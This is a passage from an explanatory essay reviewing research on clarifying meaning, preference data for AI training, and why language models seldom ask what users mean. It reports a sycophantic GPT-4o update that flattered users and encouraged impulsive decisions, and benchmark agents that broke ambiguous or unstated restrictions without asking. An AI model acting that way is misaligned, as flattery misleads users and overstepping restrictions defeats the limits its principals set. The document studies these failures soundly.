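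People checked definitions more often when they needed the answer themselves. In one experiment, participants saw a floor plan with two bedrooms and a den that someone was using as a bedroom. Some had to report the number of bedrooms for a survey, and others had to use it to look up the rent. Across complicated cases like this one, people looking something up checked definitions 48% of the time, compared with 23% for survey respondents. A misunderstanding would give someone looking up the rent the wrong figure, while in a survey it would be the researcher's problem.

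A hint that a word has unexpected limits can also prompt people to check. When asked how many people lived in a house, respondents looked up the definition in 25% of complicated cases. This rose to 43% when the question added that live-in servants count, even though the house had none.

Without such a prompt, people can understand a familiar word differently and never find out. One US survey asks, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" Researchers asked 125 people in New York what they had counted. Some had included cigars or marijuana, and others had left out cigarettes they had only puffed or hadn't bought themselves. Because of these differences, the survey misclassified 10% of the respondents as smokers or nonsmokers.

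Listeners sometimes show that they are having trouble without saying so, for instance by pausing or saying "um." In conversational face-to-face interviews in the Netherlands, where interviewers were free to help, people whose answers later proved unreliable looked away for 28% of the time they spent answering, compared with 15% for those whose answers held up. The interviewers glanced at the respondent during most of these answers but didn't offer any more explanation.

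Interviewers who are better at reading other people may at least save time. Hubbard and colleagues tested how well interviewers could judge a speaker's situation from tone of voice alone. High scorers finished the conversational questions in 2.99 minutes on average, compared with 3.49 for low scorers. Respondents changed about the same share of answers in both groups.

### From survey respondents to AI labelers

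Labelers, the people who rate or compare AI outputs for developers, can misunderstand either the developer, whose instructions describe what makes an answer good, or the user who wrote the request.

The survey experiments apply most directly to the developer's instructions. Labelers have to apply a word like "helpful" to cases the developer may never have considered, much as respondents had to decide whether a lamp was furniture. InstructGPT's contractors could ask about their instructions in a chat room. This resembles the survey methods in which only the respondent could start an explanation, which closed about half of the gap between the script and free conversation. A chat room does little for labelers who don't realize they have misunderstood, unless the developer also looks for misunderstandings and raises them.

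Developers can also write better instructions, but this works best when people make the same few mistakes. Conrad and Schober found 139 misunderstandings of a question about moving expenses. In 130 of them, people counted either their own travel costs or the cost of moving without professionals, so one extra phrase might have prevented most of the errors. But people misunderstood 23 of the 26 parts of the definition of household furniture, and a question that covered them all would be too long to use.

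Labelers have one advantage over survey respondents, who answer each question once or twice. Labelers judge many outputs, so a developer who checks their work can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the rest of their judgments.

A user's meaning is harder to recover than a survey designer's. Survey interviewers can explain "furniture" because the survey's designers have written down what they mean by it. When a user writes "Make this report shorter for the board," only that user can say what "shorter" means. A labeler who reads the whole conversation before the request is still an overhearer. The developer could tell every labeler to assume that "shorter" means fewer pages with the figures kept. The labelers would then agree, but they would all be wrong about the 40% of people who wanted a one-page summary.

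## What does a rating or a pairwise comparison leave out?

Developers have to turn labelers' judgments into scores before they can train a model on them. Suppose they show labelers two responses to "Make this report shorter for the board," a trimmed report and a one-page summary, and 60% of the labelers prefer the trimmed report. The usual tool for converting this result into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b:

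P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a)))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. If a scores one point more than b, it wins 73% of the time, and with a lead of three points it wins 95%. Developers know which answers won, and they adjust the reward model until its scores make those results as likely as possible under the formula. A win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 0.4 points.

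The predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both would not change any prediction, so you can't tell from the scores whether either answer was any good.

### How much one judgment can tell

A bit is the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Yang and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison carries at most one bit, because it has only two possible results. It carries less when one result is more likely than the other, falling to 0.97 bits if one answer has a 60% chance of winning and 0.47 bits if the chance is 90%. A rating on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four answers up to 4.6.

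This limit alone doesn't explain why a comparison teaches less than a conversation. When the colleague asks, "Do you mean fewer pages, or a one-page summary without the figures?", an answer that just picks one also carries only 0.97 bits. But that answer settles what this person wants, whereas a labeler's choice shows only how the labeler read the request. The person could give the same information by comparing two finished versions, but someone would first have to write both.

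### What more labels can't fix

Comparisons lose some information to noise, because labelers get tired, skim, or click the wrong button. If the true share of labels favoring one response is 60%, an estimate from 100 labels could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 70%, while an estimate from 10,000 would almost certainly fall between 59% and 61%. Developers can reduce this kind of error by paying for more labels.

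But even a perfectly measured 60% has several possible explanations:

- People are divided. Six in ten firmly want the trimmed report, and four in ten firmly want the summary.
- Everyone leans slightly toward the trimmed report and picks it 60% of the time.
- Two in ten want the trimmed report, and the other eight don't care. They have to choose anyway, so half of them pick each version.

If people are divided, an assistant has good reason to ask which version the user wants. If they all lean the same way or mostly don't care, it can trim the report without asking. Developers can't distinguish these three cases from anonymous comparisons of the two versions, however many they collect.

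*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) models judges who may prefer the first answer, the second, or neither, when the data record only a choice between the two. It proves that such data can't support decisions that depend on whether a judge had a preference. It also considers letting judges abstain, which would show how many decline to choose, though people can abstain for reasons other than having no preference.

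In statistics, data identify a quantity if an unlimited supply of them would determine it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what different kinds of feedback identify about a reward function, the rule that assigns a value to each outcome. Comparisons by someone who never makes a mistake reveal little more than the order of the outcomes. If that person always ranks three answers in the same order, the answers' values could be 1, 0.9 and 0, or 1, 0.1 and 0.

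If people choose the worse answer more often when two answers are close in value, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the frequency of their mistakes shows how close the answers are. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of this kind reveal the sizes of the gaps in value as well as the order. They stress that this depends heavily on people making mistakes in exactly the assumed pattern. When the judges are different people with different wishes, a 60% win rate may reflect how many of them want each answer rather than how much better one answer is than the other.

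When an assistant knows what the user means, a ranking of the possible answers is enough for it to pick the best one. An assistant that doesn't know has to weigh a 60% chance of getting the answer right against the small but certain inconvenience of asking the user a question, so it also needs to know how much better some outcomes are than others. One way to find out is to ask people to choose between gambles, such as a 60% chance of getting the right version immediately or a certainty of getting it after answering a question. Skalse and colleagues show that these choices identify the relative sizes of the differences in value between outcomes.

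### How the better response can lose

The board report shows how much this can matter. Suppose the right version is worth 1 to the user, the wrong version 0, and a clarifying question followed by the right version 0.9, because answering takes a little time. Suppose also that labelers split 60/40 between the two readings, as users do, and that each judges every response by their own reading.

| Response | Worth if the user means fewer pages (60%) | Worth if the user means a summary (40%) | Average worth | Average win rate |
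|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed report | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% |
| One-page summary | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 40% |
| Question, then the right version | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The 60% of labelers who think the user wants fewer pages rank the trimmed report first, the question second and the summary last. The other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The trimmed report therefore wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two responses, and the question wins 60% of its comparisons with the summary.

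A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these results gives the trimmed report a score of about 0.27, the question 0 and the summary about −0.27. Training on those scores would push the assistant toward trimming the report without asking, which is worth 0.6 on average, although asking first would be worth 0.9.

More labels would not help. If the question were so annoying that it was worth only 0.1, trimming immediately would be the right policy, but every labeler would still rank the three responses in the same order. The comparisons would be identical in both cases, so no method could determine from them alone which case is true.

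Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's judgment but the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge is or how they read the request. They proved that if developers compare every pair of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, in which a candidate gets a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Like other voting rules, it gives people a reason to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

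Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The information matters a lot to a minority and slightly annoys everyone else. Comparisons record only that most people prefer answers without it, so training removes it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average worth of each answer from comparisons, even with unlimited data. But they found that comparisons do rank answers correctly under some conditions, roughly when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The board report doesn't meet this condition, because the worth of each version depends on the reading and the worth of the question doesn't.

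Numerical ratings could solve the problem in this example. If labelers accurately reported how much each response was worth, developers could average the numbers and get 0.9 for the question and 0.6 for the trimmed report. For this to work, labelers would have to use the scale in the same way and judge the whole exchange. Ratings also give weight to strong feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

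Full rankings would recover some of the missing information, too. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, reports that pairwise comparisons can't identify hidden types of judges, and that developers need rankings of at least three answers to do so. In the board example, rankings would show that nobody puts the question last. Separate comparisons can't show this, because they would look the same if 20% of labelers ranked the trimmed report first, the question second and the summary last, while the other 80% were spread evenly over all six possible orders. In that case, more than a quarter of labelers would put the question last. InstructGPT's developers collected rankings but trained on pairs, which doesn't use this information. Even full rankings wouldn't reveal whether the question was worth 0.9 or 0.1.

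Comparisons can mislead even if one person with consistent values makes all of them. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) describe training as teaching a model which of its existing skills to use for each request. If the model can't tell some requests apart, it has to use the same skill for all of them. A skill that works well on every request but is never the best for any of them can then lose to one that is excellent on some and useless on others. They call the skill that works well on every request a compromise candidate, a term borrowed from elections.

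Zhao and colleagues proved that for any starting model and any training method, there are values for which the trained model falls far short of the best one available, even with unlimited and error-free comparisons. The possible shortfall grows with the number of skills the model has. This is a worst-case result and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs. They expect it mostly to affect cautious strategies, such as going back to check a line of reasoning, and to matter less for following instructions.

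Asking a clarifying question is a cautious strategy of this kind. In hindsight, it would always have been better to produce the right version immediately. Developers can tell labelers to give credit for good questions, much as Zhao and colleagues suggest for other useful habits, but then developers have to know in advance which questions are good.

The board example also favors the question, because labelers see it together with the finished report. If they saw only the assistant's first reply, they would be comparing one reply that is a document with another that is only a question. Many would probably value the question less, which may be one reason that models trained on such judgments seldom ask questions.

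### Why labelers disagree

The example assumes that labelers disagree because they read a request differently. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how often labelers disagree, using two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs, labelers disagreed about the better answer in 39% of cases, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%.

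The researchers then read samples of these disagreements and recorded the likely causes, allowing more than one for each case.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." PostgreSQL is a database program. One answer described the program in the first person, while the other showed its command prompt and waited for input. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

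The 20% and 22% probably understate how often a request left out what the labelers needed to know. Zhang and colleagues count a request as underspecified only if the answers reflect different readings of the task. The broader definition used so far also includes requests that don't indicate how long or how technical the answer should be. Some disagreements between labelers would presumably remain even if the user had been clear, because labelers also have their own tastes.

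Standard reward models don't preserve these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gap between a model's scores for two responses could help identify the pairs people disagreed on. Bradley-Terry models got between 0.44 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect method gets 1. Training on every individual judgment instead of the majority's choice made little difference.

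The results improved when the researchers trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer. The best of these scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and predicted people's choices about as well as the standard models did. Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed a similar approach and tested it on data from Anthropic, in which some labelers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer for 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant into misbehaving. When they judged each answer by the low end of its predicted range instead, the figure fell to 13%, and the model still recognized helpful answers almost as well.

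An assistant could infer from a wide range of scores that a trimmed board report will please some people and disappoint others, but the scores wouldn't show which group this user belongs to.

### What changes when judges have more context

If missing context causes disagreement, supplying it should make people agree more. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, tested this with requests from five collections used to evaluate language models. They had language models create the context by writing follow-up questions for each request, along with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. Human judges then compared responses from three pairs of models, with three judges for each comparison.

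Without context, an average of 66% to 71% of judges sided with the majority, depending on the pair of models. This rose to between 71% and 75% when the judges saw the context, and to between 74% and 76% when the models had also seen it before answering. The increases were modest, and only one of the six was statistically significant. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, when one answer met more of the stated needs than the other. Judges with context were also less likely to explain their choice by surface features such as style.

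Context could also change which model won. Without it, human judges preferred Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, with the rest tied. Giving the context to the judges alone hardly changed this. When the models had it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, so the human preference reversed only when the models wrote new answers. AI judges did reverse their verdict on the same answers, preferring Gemini by 53% to 39% without the context and GPT-4o by 54% to 46% with it.

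The researchers made up the context, so greater agreement doesn't mean that judges came closer to what the original users wanted. Telling every labeler that "shorter" means fewer pages would likewise raise agreement without showing what the user meant. Context can also make a clarifying question look pointless. A judge who already knows that the user wants fewer pages will prefer the trimmed report to a question, even though the assistant couldn't have known that.

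*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a labeler's answer can express a stable preference, a weak one that the task helped to create, or none at all, and that researchers have no good way to tell which. In the telephone survey, nearly one in five opinions changed within a single call, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

### When users judge their own answers

Asking users to judge the answers to their own requests avoids one of these problems, because they know what they meant. But their approval can also mislead, as OpenAI's experience in April 2025 shows. The company released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

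OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. The company considered this feedback useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but user feedback can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. That was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy the new reward caused.

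A thumbs up shows that a user liked an answer, but not whether they liked it because it solved a problem or because it told them what they wanted to hear. The rating also comes too early to show whether the advice was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

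More feedback of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and got good results from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers who had talked with the model reported that its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the user results and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

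### Measuring feedback against repair

A system can treat very different kinds of feedback, such as a thumbs up, a comparison or a spoken correction, as evidence about what a person wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single way to do this, mainly for robots. It treats each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people are more likely to choose an option the better it gets them what they want. To interpret the feedback, a system needs to know what the options were and what behavior each one stands for.

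In a comparison, the options are the two answers, and the theory reduces to a version of the Bradley-Terry model. The options are less obvious for a thumbs down. Jeon and colleagues note that people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations, and therefore treat punishment as a choice of what the person expected over what the robot did, although the robot may never have seen the expected behavior. When people give a verbal instruction, the options are everything they could have said. Someone who warns a robot not to go into the water probably doesn't want it to stand still, because they could have told it to stop.

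In a pairwise comparison, the developer picks the two options, and the labeler can't choose a third. If both answers are one-page summaries, choosing between them can't show that the user wanted fewer pages with the figures kept. The colleague also asks about two options, but the person can reply, "Neither, just cut the appendix."

The theory can also mislead developers who get the details wrong. It assumes that people choose according to the wishes the system is meant to learn, but a labeler guessing what a stranger meant may choose according to their own wishes or someone else's. If labelers must pick a winner when they have no preference, the system will treat their random picks as preferences.

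The table below compares four kinds of feedback with the six jobs that repair does in the board report example.

| Job | Thumbs up or down | Rating on a scale | Comparison | Comparison with written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal trouble | Yes, with a thumbs down | Yes, with a low score | No, one answer can win even if both are wrong | If the reasons mention it |
| Locate it | No | Only roughly, with separate scales for qualities such as accuracy and length | No | Often |
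| Propose a reading | No | No | Only if the answers happen to reflect different readings | If the judge states one |
| Have it confirmed | Only indirectly, and only by the user | Only indirectly, and only by the user | Only indirectly, and only by the user | Only if the user is the judge |
| Correct it after seeing the result | Rejects the answer but doesn't correct it | Rejects the answer but doesn't correct it | Only if the other answer is right | Yes, if the user explains what to change |
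| Leave a shared record | No | No | No | Only if the assistant keeps the reasons for later conversations |

Records of ratings and comparisons usually become training data. The user can't refer back to them later, and the assistant can't look up what "shorter" meant to that user. Training on them may slightly change how the assistant responds to everyone who makes a similar request.

### Ratings, comparisons and reasons on the same data

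Written reasons do more of these jobs than a bare choice, but they help a system only if its training can use them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had labelers rate each answer on a five-point scale, then indicate which of two answers was better and by how much, and explain their choice. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of feedback and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs in which one answer counts as correct.

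Models trained on helpfulness ratings got 93.0% right. Models trained on comparisons got 92.7% when the training took into account how strongly labelers preferred the winner, and 91.5% when it didn't. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons raised the result to 93.7%, so each seems to contain something that the other lacks.

Wang and colleagues trained a model to write out a labeler's explanation and then pick a winner. It scored 88.1%, while a similar model that only had to name the winner scored 90.0%. The researchers caution that the data covered fewer than 7,000 comparisons and that labelers could explain themselves in any form. The result counts against this way of learning from reasons, but other ways of learning from words may do better.

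The near tie between ratings and comparisons doesn't show which is better for requests like the one about the board report. Before training on the comparisons, the researchers removed the 10% of tasks on which labelers differed most, then those with an average preference close to zero. This made the remaining labels much more consistent, but it also removed many of the cases where people might have read a request differently. RewardBench has a fixed winner for every pair, so it can't give a model credit for recognizing that the right answer depends on the user.

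### Why developers use comparisons anyway

Comparisons are quick and cheap to collect, and they are easy to combine because every judgment has the same form. People also don't have to explain their choices. Someone may see immediately that one poem is better than another without being able to describe the difference, and labelers who write badly can still choose well. Zhao and colleagues prove that there are things comparisons can't do, but they also credit comparisons with rewarding subtle improvements in quality.

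Comparisons can also pick up differences that are too small to show up in ratings. When the labelers in HelpSteer2-Preference had given two answers the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, they still showed a consistent preference for one of them in nearly half of the cases.

These advantages matter most when the request is clear and people broadly agree on what makes a good answer. A developer who wants an assistant to write clearer sentences can learn a lot from thousands of comparisons, and asking each labeler for a long written explanation would waste money.

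Comparisons may also work better later in learning. In simulations by Jeon et al., a robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do, were most informative at first, when the robot knew little about what the person wanted. Comparisons became more useful later, for fine adjustments. Likewise, once the colleague knows that "shorter" means fewer pages with the figures kept, it makes sense to show the person two trimmed drafts and ask which is better.

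## Why do language models rarely check what the user meant?

When someone types "Make this report shorter for the board", an AI assistant will usually pick one interpretation and start cutting without asking what the user meant. Researchers first measured in 2023 how rarely language models check. They have since studied this behavior in real conversations, newer models and coding agents, and have tested some explanations for it.

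### Replaying human conversations

Shaikh and colleagues used 300 written conversations between two people, 100 each from emotional support, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, the researchers gave the conversation so far to GPT-3.5, a model then used in ChatGPT, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the grounding acts in the human and AI messages. The person and the model were replying to the same conversation, so differences in topic or partner can't explain the results.

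On average, GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than people did. The table shows the share of messages that contained each kind.

| Grounding act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 10.8% | 12.0% | 11.6% | 8.2% | 1.7% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 1.1% | 16.6% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 1.8% |
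| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

People didn't ask many clarifying questions either, so a model should be judged by whether it asks at the right moments. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5's agreement with people averaged about 11 for follow-up questions and acknowledgments and 0.2 for clarifying questions. People agreed with one another far more, averaging about 37.5 on the emotional support conversations, though even they often disagreed about when to ask.

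The replay tested one message at a time and then returned to the human transcript, so it can't show what happens when a model's own replies shape the conversation.

### Who does the checking in real conversations

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied about 55,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,000 from Bing Chat. For comparison, they included 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which a person played the assistant.

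Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. Instead of asking, the models often said more than the user had reasonably asked for. They did this in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. The researchers treat these long replies as an inefficient way to avoid misunderstandings. For example, an assistant that isn't sure what "shorter" means could send both a trimmed report and a one-page summary and leave the user to choose.

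Despite the threefold difference in clarifying, the models asked about as often as people who played the assistant, who clarified in only 2% of their turns. The bigger difference was in the work left to users, who corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with an AI assistant and 3% with a person. This comparison is rough because the tasks were not the same. Some WildChat users also gave up and started again. Among people with several sessions, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or reworded version of a request from the previous half hour.

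Problems also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn would correct or reword something was 0.12 at first but 0.30 right after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. The researchers describe this as failures compounding, but because some requests are harder than others, the same pattern would appear even if no misunderstanding caused the next.

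From the WildChat data, the researchers built a benchmark called RIFTS, which consists of 1,740 opening requests. To choose them, they trained a small model to predict what a user would do next from the request alone, without seeing the assistant's reply. This is difficult, and the predictions scored only 0.61 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5. The researchers kept requests for which the prediction was both correct and especially confident. An assistant passes if it does the following:

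- It asks a clarifying question when the user was likely to have to correct or clarify something.
- It asks a follow-up question when the user was likely to ask for more.
- It does neither when the user was likely to do none of these things.

Seven models averaged 23%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27%. The models were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time when one was. The researchers compare these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing, but a model that never asked anything would score 24%, because about a quarter of the test requests need no question. The scores therefore mostly reflect that these models almost never asked.

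It is less certain whether the models should have asked. One request in RIFTS reads "I need to remove a heart," which hardly anyone could answer without first asking a question. Another is "What causes tailbone pain?" An assistant can give a useful answer to that immediately, even if the user then writes back with more details.

### Newer models and vaguer requests

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, wanted requests where they knew exactly what was missing. They took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial AI assistant, listed each one's goals and details, and made two vaguer versions of each. In one example, a user wants an article summarized in five bullet points that focus on the economic implications. The first vaguer version keeps the bullet points and the focus but asks the assistant only to "work on" the article. The second is just "Help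 me work on this article."

The resulting benchmark, VagueBench, tests models on 250 requests in all three versions. The table shows how often models from three leading companies responded to the vague ones with a question.

| Model | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and most details missing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

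Two people judged a sample of 100 vague requests and decided that a clarifying question was justified for 96% to 98% of the first kind and all of the second. But they saw each vague request next to the complete one, so they already knew what was missing. Someone who saw only "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" might reasonably guess that the user wanted a summary. Requests of the first kind still contained 77% of the original information on average, compared with 19% for the second kind, so the right-hand column is the stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked no more often about requests of the second kind than about those of the first.

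### Solving a puzzle with an AI partner

An assistant can also fail to check during a longer task, when the person is still there to answer. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, adapted a puzzle from research on human pairs, similar to the tangram task. One partner, the Helper, sees a pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, has 24 pieces, many of them alike, and must recreate the pattern from the Helper's typed instructions. Forty people each solved a practice puzzle and four more with GPT-4.1, which was the Helper for half of them and the Worker for the rest. In half of the pairs, the Helper could see the Worker's progress.

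Pairs got more puzzles exactly right when the Helper could see the work. In earlier experiments, human pairs who lost this view made up for it with more questions and confirmations. Here, though, GPT-4.1 as the Worker and people as the Helper both clarified and repaired significantly less without a shared view, and most messages accepted what the other had said. In one exchange, a person asked GPT-4.1 whether a piece was in the right place. It replied that it couldn't see the person's progress and moved on to the next piece without asking what the person had done.

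The pairs didn't become more accurate over the four puzzles, although the same pieces kept appearing. People adapted to their partner. For example, some started using the pieces' identification numbers when GPT-4.1 mentioned them. GPT-4.1 continued to describe pieces at length, whereas Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students soon needed only a few words.

The study tested only one model, which was no longer new, and had no human pairs of its own for comparison. People may check less when they know their partner is a machine, so the lack of repair may not be due entirely to the model.

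### Agents that act on a guess

Guessing can do more harm when an AI system acts on a request instead of just replying. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3, on 48 computer tasks, such as setting who may open a folder. Each task had six unclear versions, in which the goal, the necessary background or the limits on the agent's actions were either ambiguous or missing.

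With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs, but when the goal was missing, they succeeded in only 12.5%. Unclear restrictions caused a less visible problem, because the agents usually finished the work but broke the rules. When a restriction was worded ambiguously, they completed 72% of runs but kept to the intended rules in only 47%. When the restriction was missing, they kept to it in 5%. Blaming an agent for breaking a rule it couldn't have known about seems unfair, so the ambiguous cases are a better test. In those, the agents could have asked what the wording meant, but they seldom did.

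How often agents asked also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages the information it receives. On average across the unclear tasks, the same five models asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and 26.6% in a fourth, so the harness is part of the reason agents rarely ask.

Models also differ in how often they ask questions. In 300 simulated office tasks analyzed in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that nearly all the models it tested asked fewer questions about ambiguous programming tasks than the tasks required. Letting a model reason at length before it answered improved its code but didn't make it ask more questions.

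Coding agents do ask questions in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous.

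But many of these questions weren't about what the user meant. Claude Code most often stopped work to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Offering a choice can check what the user meant, as "You mean Anna?" does, if the options reflect different readings of the request, but it may also concern a technical decision the user had never considered. Claude sorted the stops into these categories itself, and Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

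### What preference optimization changes

If labelers undervalue questions, training on their preferences could make models ask fewer of them. Shaikh and colleagues tested whether this kind of training changes how models ground. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in two stages and saved ten versions during each. Then they replayed the emotional support conversations with every version.

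The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to imitate example answers and had no measurable effect on how well the model's grounding acts matched those of people. The second stage, direct preference optimization, made the match worse the longer it continued. The correlation between the amount of training and agreement with people was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 would be a perfectly steady decline.

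A likely reason is the preference data, which came from UltraFeedback, a collection in which an AI model judged the answers. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures count questions of every kind, including ones like "Does that help?", so they don't show how the judge treated good clarifying questions. The example answers used in the first stage also gave little training in asking, since only 11.83% of those conversations contained any question from the assistant.

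The researchers found a similar effect in Llama models that others had trained on human preferences. Agreement with human grounding fell by 39.0% after reinforcement learning and by 42.5% after direct preference optimization. The number of grounding acts fell much less, by 7.0% and 12.1%. Preference optimization seems mainly to have made these models worse at choosing when to ask or acknowledge, and only slightly less likely to do so.

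This is the most direct evidence about the cause, but it leaves a lot unexplained. After supervised fine-tuning alone, Mistral asked clarifying questions in about 0.5% of its messages, compared with 3.1% for people, so most of the gap existed before preference optimization. The models were also small, and the detailed test used a single training run for each stage.

### Learning from one reply at a time

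A broader explanation is that most training rewards a model for its next reply, while the benefit of a clarifying question comes only later in the conversation. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that labelers who judge single replies favor those that are immediately relevant. If so, replacing the labelers would make little difference as long as the new ones still saw only one reply.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained a model by rewarding its questions according to what they led to, and it then asked clarifying questions about roughly nine in ten vague requests. This shows that a different kind of training can produce questions, but not that single-reply training had suppressed them.

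Some of the tendency may predate both kinds of training. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues cite research showing that models lean toward following instructions even before anyone trains them to, probably because the text they first learn from contains so many how-to articles. Most writing also comes from authors who couldn't ask their readers questions.

### When guessing makes sense

A model may also have a good reason not to ask. In a chat, a wrong guess is often easy to fix, because the user can say, "No, I meant fewer pages," and get a new version in seconds. In the earlier example, the right version was worth 1 to the user, or 0.9 if the assistant asked a question first. Suppose a wrong version followed by a correction is worth 0.8. An assistant that always trims the report first then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92, slightly more than the 0.9 it would get by asking. But if the user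 corrects the assistant only after sending the report to the board, that outcome may be worth 0.2, and guessing averages just 0.68.

Developers sometimes want a model to guess. In published instructions, Anthropic tells Claude to do its best with an ambiguous request before asking for clarification, and to try not to ask more than one question per reply. A model may therefore ask few questions on VagueBench partly because its developer wanted a chat assistant that tries to answer before asking. A model can also answer first and ask afterward, which gives the user something to correct. A test that requires a question instead of an answer may give no credit for this.

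The argument is much weaker when mistakes can do serious harm. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file on it. The company wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. The agents in AM-Bench did not reliably do this. Agents that guessed only when it was safe should have asked more when they were unsure what they were allowed to do, but Huang and colleagues found that these agents rarely asked about unclear restrictions.

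These explanations are compatible. A model has good reason to answer a question about tailbone pain without asking anything first, because the user can easily correct a misunderstanding. Training that favors complete answers helps explain why models also answer without asking when doing so makes less sense.

### More questions, but not better ones

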